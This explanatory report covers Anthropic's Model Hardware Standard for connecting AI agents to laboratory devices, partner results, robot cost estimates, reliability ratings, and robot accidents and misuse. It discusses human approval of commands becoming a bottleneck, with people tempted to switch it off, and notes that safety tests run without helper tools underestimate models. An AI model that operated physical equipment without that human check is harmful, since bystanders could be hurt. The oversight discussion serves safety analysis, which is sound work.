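On 27 August 2026, Anthropic released an early version of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification for connecting AI agents to physical devices. It began as a collaboration with HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. Anthropic says connecting equipment in laboratories and factories typically takes weeks or months, and that MHS cuts this to hours or minutes. Anthropic supports the claim with examples from partners rather than a timed comparison like the one in Project Fetch.

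The standard starts with a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. Manufacturers usually give each device its own commands, so a program for one microscope may be useless with another. An MHS driver uses the same simple commands for every device. "Read" gets a value, such as a temperature, and "write" sets one. The driver also announces the device in a standard format so that agents and other devices on the network can find it.

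Next, the user describes the device to the agent in ordinary language, or answers an agent's questions about it. The description can include facts that a program could not work out from code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses it to produce a reference file listing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust, and which safety limits apply. If a heater's file gave a limit of 90 degrees, for example, an agent could set the heater to 60, but the driver should refuse a command to set it to 120.

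The agent can then control the device one step at a time or, when that would be too slow, write a script that runs without the model. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while a model that doesn't reason before answering can give one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to check how far the beam had moved, and tried again. It then used what it had learned to write a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

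A reference file naming the right software library and network settings for the robot could have saved Team Claude-less a lot of trouble. Opus 4.7 worked these out without one, but even strong models probably need a standard for many laboratory instruments. People have written a lot about the Go2 online, while Anthropic points out that information about other devices often exists only in paper manuals or in the heads of the people who use them.

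MHS also works with models from other companies. Jonah Cool of Anthropic said the company wants to keep scientists from depending on one vendor (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*). But the standard cannot yet connect devices without a programming interface, and Anthropic is working with manufacturers to add one.

### First results from laboratories

QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers from neutral atoms, used MHS to give an AI agent control over parts of its laser system. The lasers have to stay locked to an extremely precise frequency to interact with the atoms. The agent developed a controller that recovers a lost lock 99.3% of the time without human help, according to Anthropic. At that rate, if a laser lost its lock once an hour, a person would have to step in about every six days.

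Anthropic does not say how many recoveries this figure covers or how well QuEra's previous method worked, so it is hard to tell how much the agent improved on that method. The laser was probably also an easier case than the beach ball, because a program can measure its frequency precisely and a failed attempt usually leaves conditions much the same.

The biotechnology company Genentech had a more mixed experience. Its researchers tested MHS on a standard procedure for measuring the protein in a sample, using a robotic arm, a plate reader and a liquid handler (a machine that measures out small amounts of liquid). Some samples foamed and caused errors. Claude mistook these for software bugs, and the researchers had to guide it to see that the problem needed a physical fix. Without them, it might have kept rewriting working code. MHS saved Genentech some programming, but the company still needed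 someone who understood how foam affects a protein sample.

Other partners mainly report faster or simpler work:

- Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran experiments on the effects of different doses about three times faster than before. Their agent coordinated equipment on three computers with incompatible interfaces.
- A scientist at Janelia used MHS to bring together a microscope setup that had needed seven separate programs from different vendors.
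- A doctoral student at the University of Washington had an agent watch a DNA-copying reaction and stop it at the right moment.

These are encouraging examples, but Anthropic selected them for its own announcement, and partners whose projects went badly are less likely to appear there.

### Why faster setup does not make robots cheap

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), released a month after MHS, suggests that programming is only a small part of what keeps robots out of most jobs. Its "robot exposure index" estimates how much of the work in the US economy existing robots can do.

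The index covers about 19,000 tasks in about 900 occupations, weighted by working time and employment, according to the Korean news report *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026). For each physical task, the researchers assessed whether a robot could do it only in a place designed for robots, such as an assembly line, in a fairly orderly workplace as well, such as a warehouse, or even somewhere unpredictable, such as a street.

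Physical tasks make up 46% of working time, and robots can do 74% of that work in at least one of these settings, or 34% of all working hours. Driving and warehouse jobs score high, while nursing and general repair score low. But robots are cheaper than people only for tasks that take up 0.3% of working time, which is less than 1% of the work they can do.

The cost estimate covers a robot's purchase, installation, maintenance, power and human supervision, according to *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, a Japanese article on the study (中村, 2026). Welding shows why the total is so high. A robot with a camera can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result. 최 reports that automating the whole job would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Even if setup made up half of that cost and AI eliminated it, the robots would still cost two and a half times as much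 as the welder.

Anthropic estimates that the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, as they have in the past. After 40 years at that rate, a robot would cost about 30% of today's price (0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30). A 20% fall, which would take about seven years, would raise the share only to 0.8%.

The 40-year estimate depends heavily on how fast prices fall. At 10% a year, they would reach the same level in under 12 years. The calculation also holds wages and the content of jobs fixed, although Nakamura notes that the study includes scenarios with faster progress. Claude did much of the rating of tasks, robot abilities and costs, and nobody measured the results in real workplaces. The 0.3% is therefore a rough estimate, but it is so far below 34% that fairly large errors would not change the main finding.

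*Why should we think about robots doing tasks instead of jobs*, by RethinkX, a think tank that predicts rapid technological change, takes nearly the opposite view. It describes humanoid robots as already approaching the cost of human labour across much of the global economy. This would be even more surprising than parity in the US, since most countries have lower wages. Comparing a robot's price with a worker's wage only works if the robot can do the worker's job without much help. On price alone, the claim looks plausible, since the humanoid robot Neo costs $500 a month, far less than a full-time worker in the US.

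If robots become cheaper, the workers most affected will more often be men and people with less education and lower pay. Anthropic found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs more exposed to robots. Robots may not have caused the whole difference, because the same jobs may also have been more exposed to foreign competition.

### Where robots already work reliably

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, rated how well robots could do 14 tasks without human control. The ratings reflect reliability, speed, cost and whether a robot could cope with new objects and places.

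| Rating in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking and placing varied items; underwater inspection |
| In pilot use | Carrying a person around a building; delivering food |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
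| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots are generally better at moving around than at handling things. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. In Project Fetch, Claude could likewise get the robot behind the ball but could not push it accurately. Warehouse picking is the main exception. It is over 99% reliable, according to roboticists Rivière and Denain interviewed, partly because a company can design the warehouse around the robot.

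The robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but this is less of a problem than it seems because they can work longer. In a 20-hour day, a robot working at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours of human work, though one working at a tenth does only two. A robot dog would have trouble working that long, because even the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a battery.

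Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Faster programming could help, because a robot doesn't need to be as adaptable if a coding agent can adapt it to a new type of package in a few minutes. This would work better in a warehouse, where someone can test the new program, than in a home, where few people would want to wait for new software for each new object, such as a frying pan.

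### Is it too early to speak of "physical AI"?

Forlini quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, an advocate of "physical AI," predicting that "every industrial company will become a robotics company."

Others think the evidence does not yet support such expectations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) contrasts the attention humanoid robots get with that report's finding that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. Language models also struggle with simpler tasks. When Berman and colleagues asked models to steer a real Go2 once around an office hallway using only its camera, every model failed. Some missed the turn, and others incorrectly identified their location as inside a corridor.

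But sceptics have also been wrong. The creator of a set of robot challenges admits in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he "wildly underestimated" what simple robots could do. He had assumed that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone. The robots were still a long way from reliable use, however. Their success rate on his challenges averaged only about 52%, and Rivière and Denain found no demonstration that the robot could open locks other than the ones it was shown with.

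Ilie and colleagues expect models to use off-the-shelf machines "at least for limited purposes". The household results are consistent with that, because an agent that cannot fold a shirt can still keep a laser on frequency. "Physical AI" seems a reasonable description of what some laboratories are doing, but the term is premature if it suggests that general-purpose robots will soon take over ordinary physical work.

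### Accidents and misuse

Faster setup will probably put more robots in the hands of people who don't know what can go wrong, as Team Claude found when its robot headed for the other team's table. The model can also misinterpret the camera image. In one of Berman and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was steering a real Go2 using a crosshair drawn on the camera image. It detected a small trash can, misjudged it as safely to the left, and walked the robot straight into it. The robot caught a leg on the can and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot charging towards its target's reflection in a glass door, and someone stopped it before it hit the glass.

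In both cases, the robot followed the model's commands. Limits on speed or force would reduce the damage from such mistakes but not prevent them. An independent obstacle sensor that could stop the robot would probably have helped with the trash can. It might not have helped with the door, because lidar often has trouble detecting glass.

A robot arm fixed to a bench can still spill, crush or break things. Berman and colleagues think it is already plausible for a language model to control an arm in laboratories and light manufacturing. They also found that a small tool can make a model much more capable. When they gave Claude Mythos Preview a cursor that reported the object and distance at a chosen point in the image, its success rate on ten tasks with a simulated arm rose from 6% to 32%. A safety test without the cursor would have badly underestimated the model's abilities. The same could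 happen with MHS, which gives models better information about devices. Developers should therefore test a model together with its connections to devices.

The main concern about misuse is that cheap hardware becomes easier to use for harm, because a capable model can do part of the programming for people who don't know how to program a robot or drone. Robots are better at moving than at handling objects, so the more immediate danger is probably unwanted surveillance, such as using a drone to follow someone, a task Drone-Bench tests.

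Anthropic has so far offered MHS only to a first group of research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. It says it will use this period to develop safety evaluations with its partners, and that it is preparing a "physical safety roadmap" to strengthen its policies and enforcement against misuse. It plans to publish what it learns as guidance when it open-sources the standard.

A gradual release of MHS is sensible, but Anthropic will have much less control afterwards. It can suspend a Claude user who breaks its rules, but not someone who uses MHS with an open-weight model on their own computer. The safety limits in the reference file also protect better against mistakes than against misuse, because whoever describes the device can presumably leave them out or set them too high. Still, keeping MHS private would not prevent much misuse, since many developers already use Claude Code to control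 individual devices.

### Will people keep approving commands?

In the 2026 rerun, a researcher approved Claude's commands before they ran. As models get faster, such approvals take up a larger share of the total time. Suppose they took two of the 12 minutes Claude needed for the five tasks. That would be about a sixth of Claude's time, but less than 1% of Team Claude's 264 minutes. If a later model did its part ten times faster, it would need only one minute while the approvals still took two, and anyone in a hurry would be tempted to switch them off.

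Anthropic's staff already have this problem with software. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents that staff were using interactively worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. This may be the only practical solution, but a tool that reports a mistake afterwards is less useful with robots, because nobody can undo a collision the way a programmer can often undo a bad change to a file.

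Companies also have a financial reason to reduce human supervision. It is one of the expenses in the robot exposure index, so a company can make a robot look more competitive by having one person watch ten robots instead of two. That might be safe in a fenced-off part of a warehouse but reckless in a corridor full of people.

Nobody can check 83 commands a second, so a person can't approve each command sent to a fast machine. A person can instead read the script and the safety limits before the machine starts, which is one advantage of having the model write a script rather than choose every movement. Reading the script won't reveal everything that might happen in the room, so someone also needs to be able to stop the machine, as a person standing nearby did in both of Berman and colleagues' mishaps.
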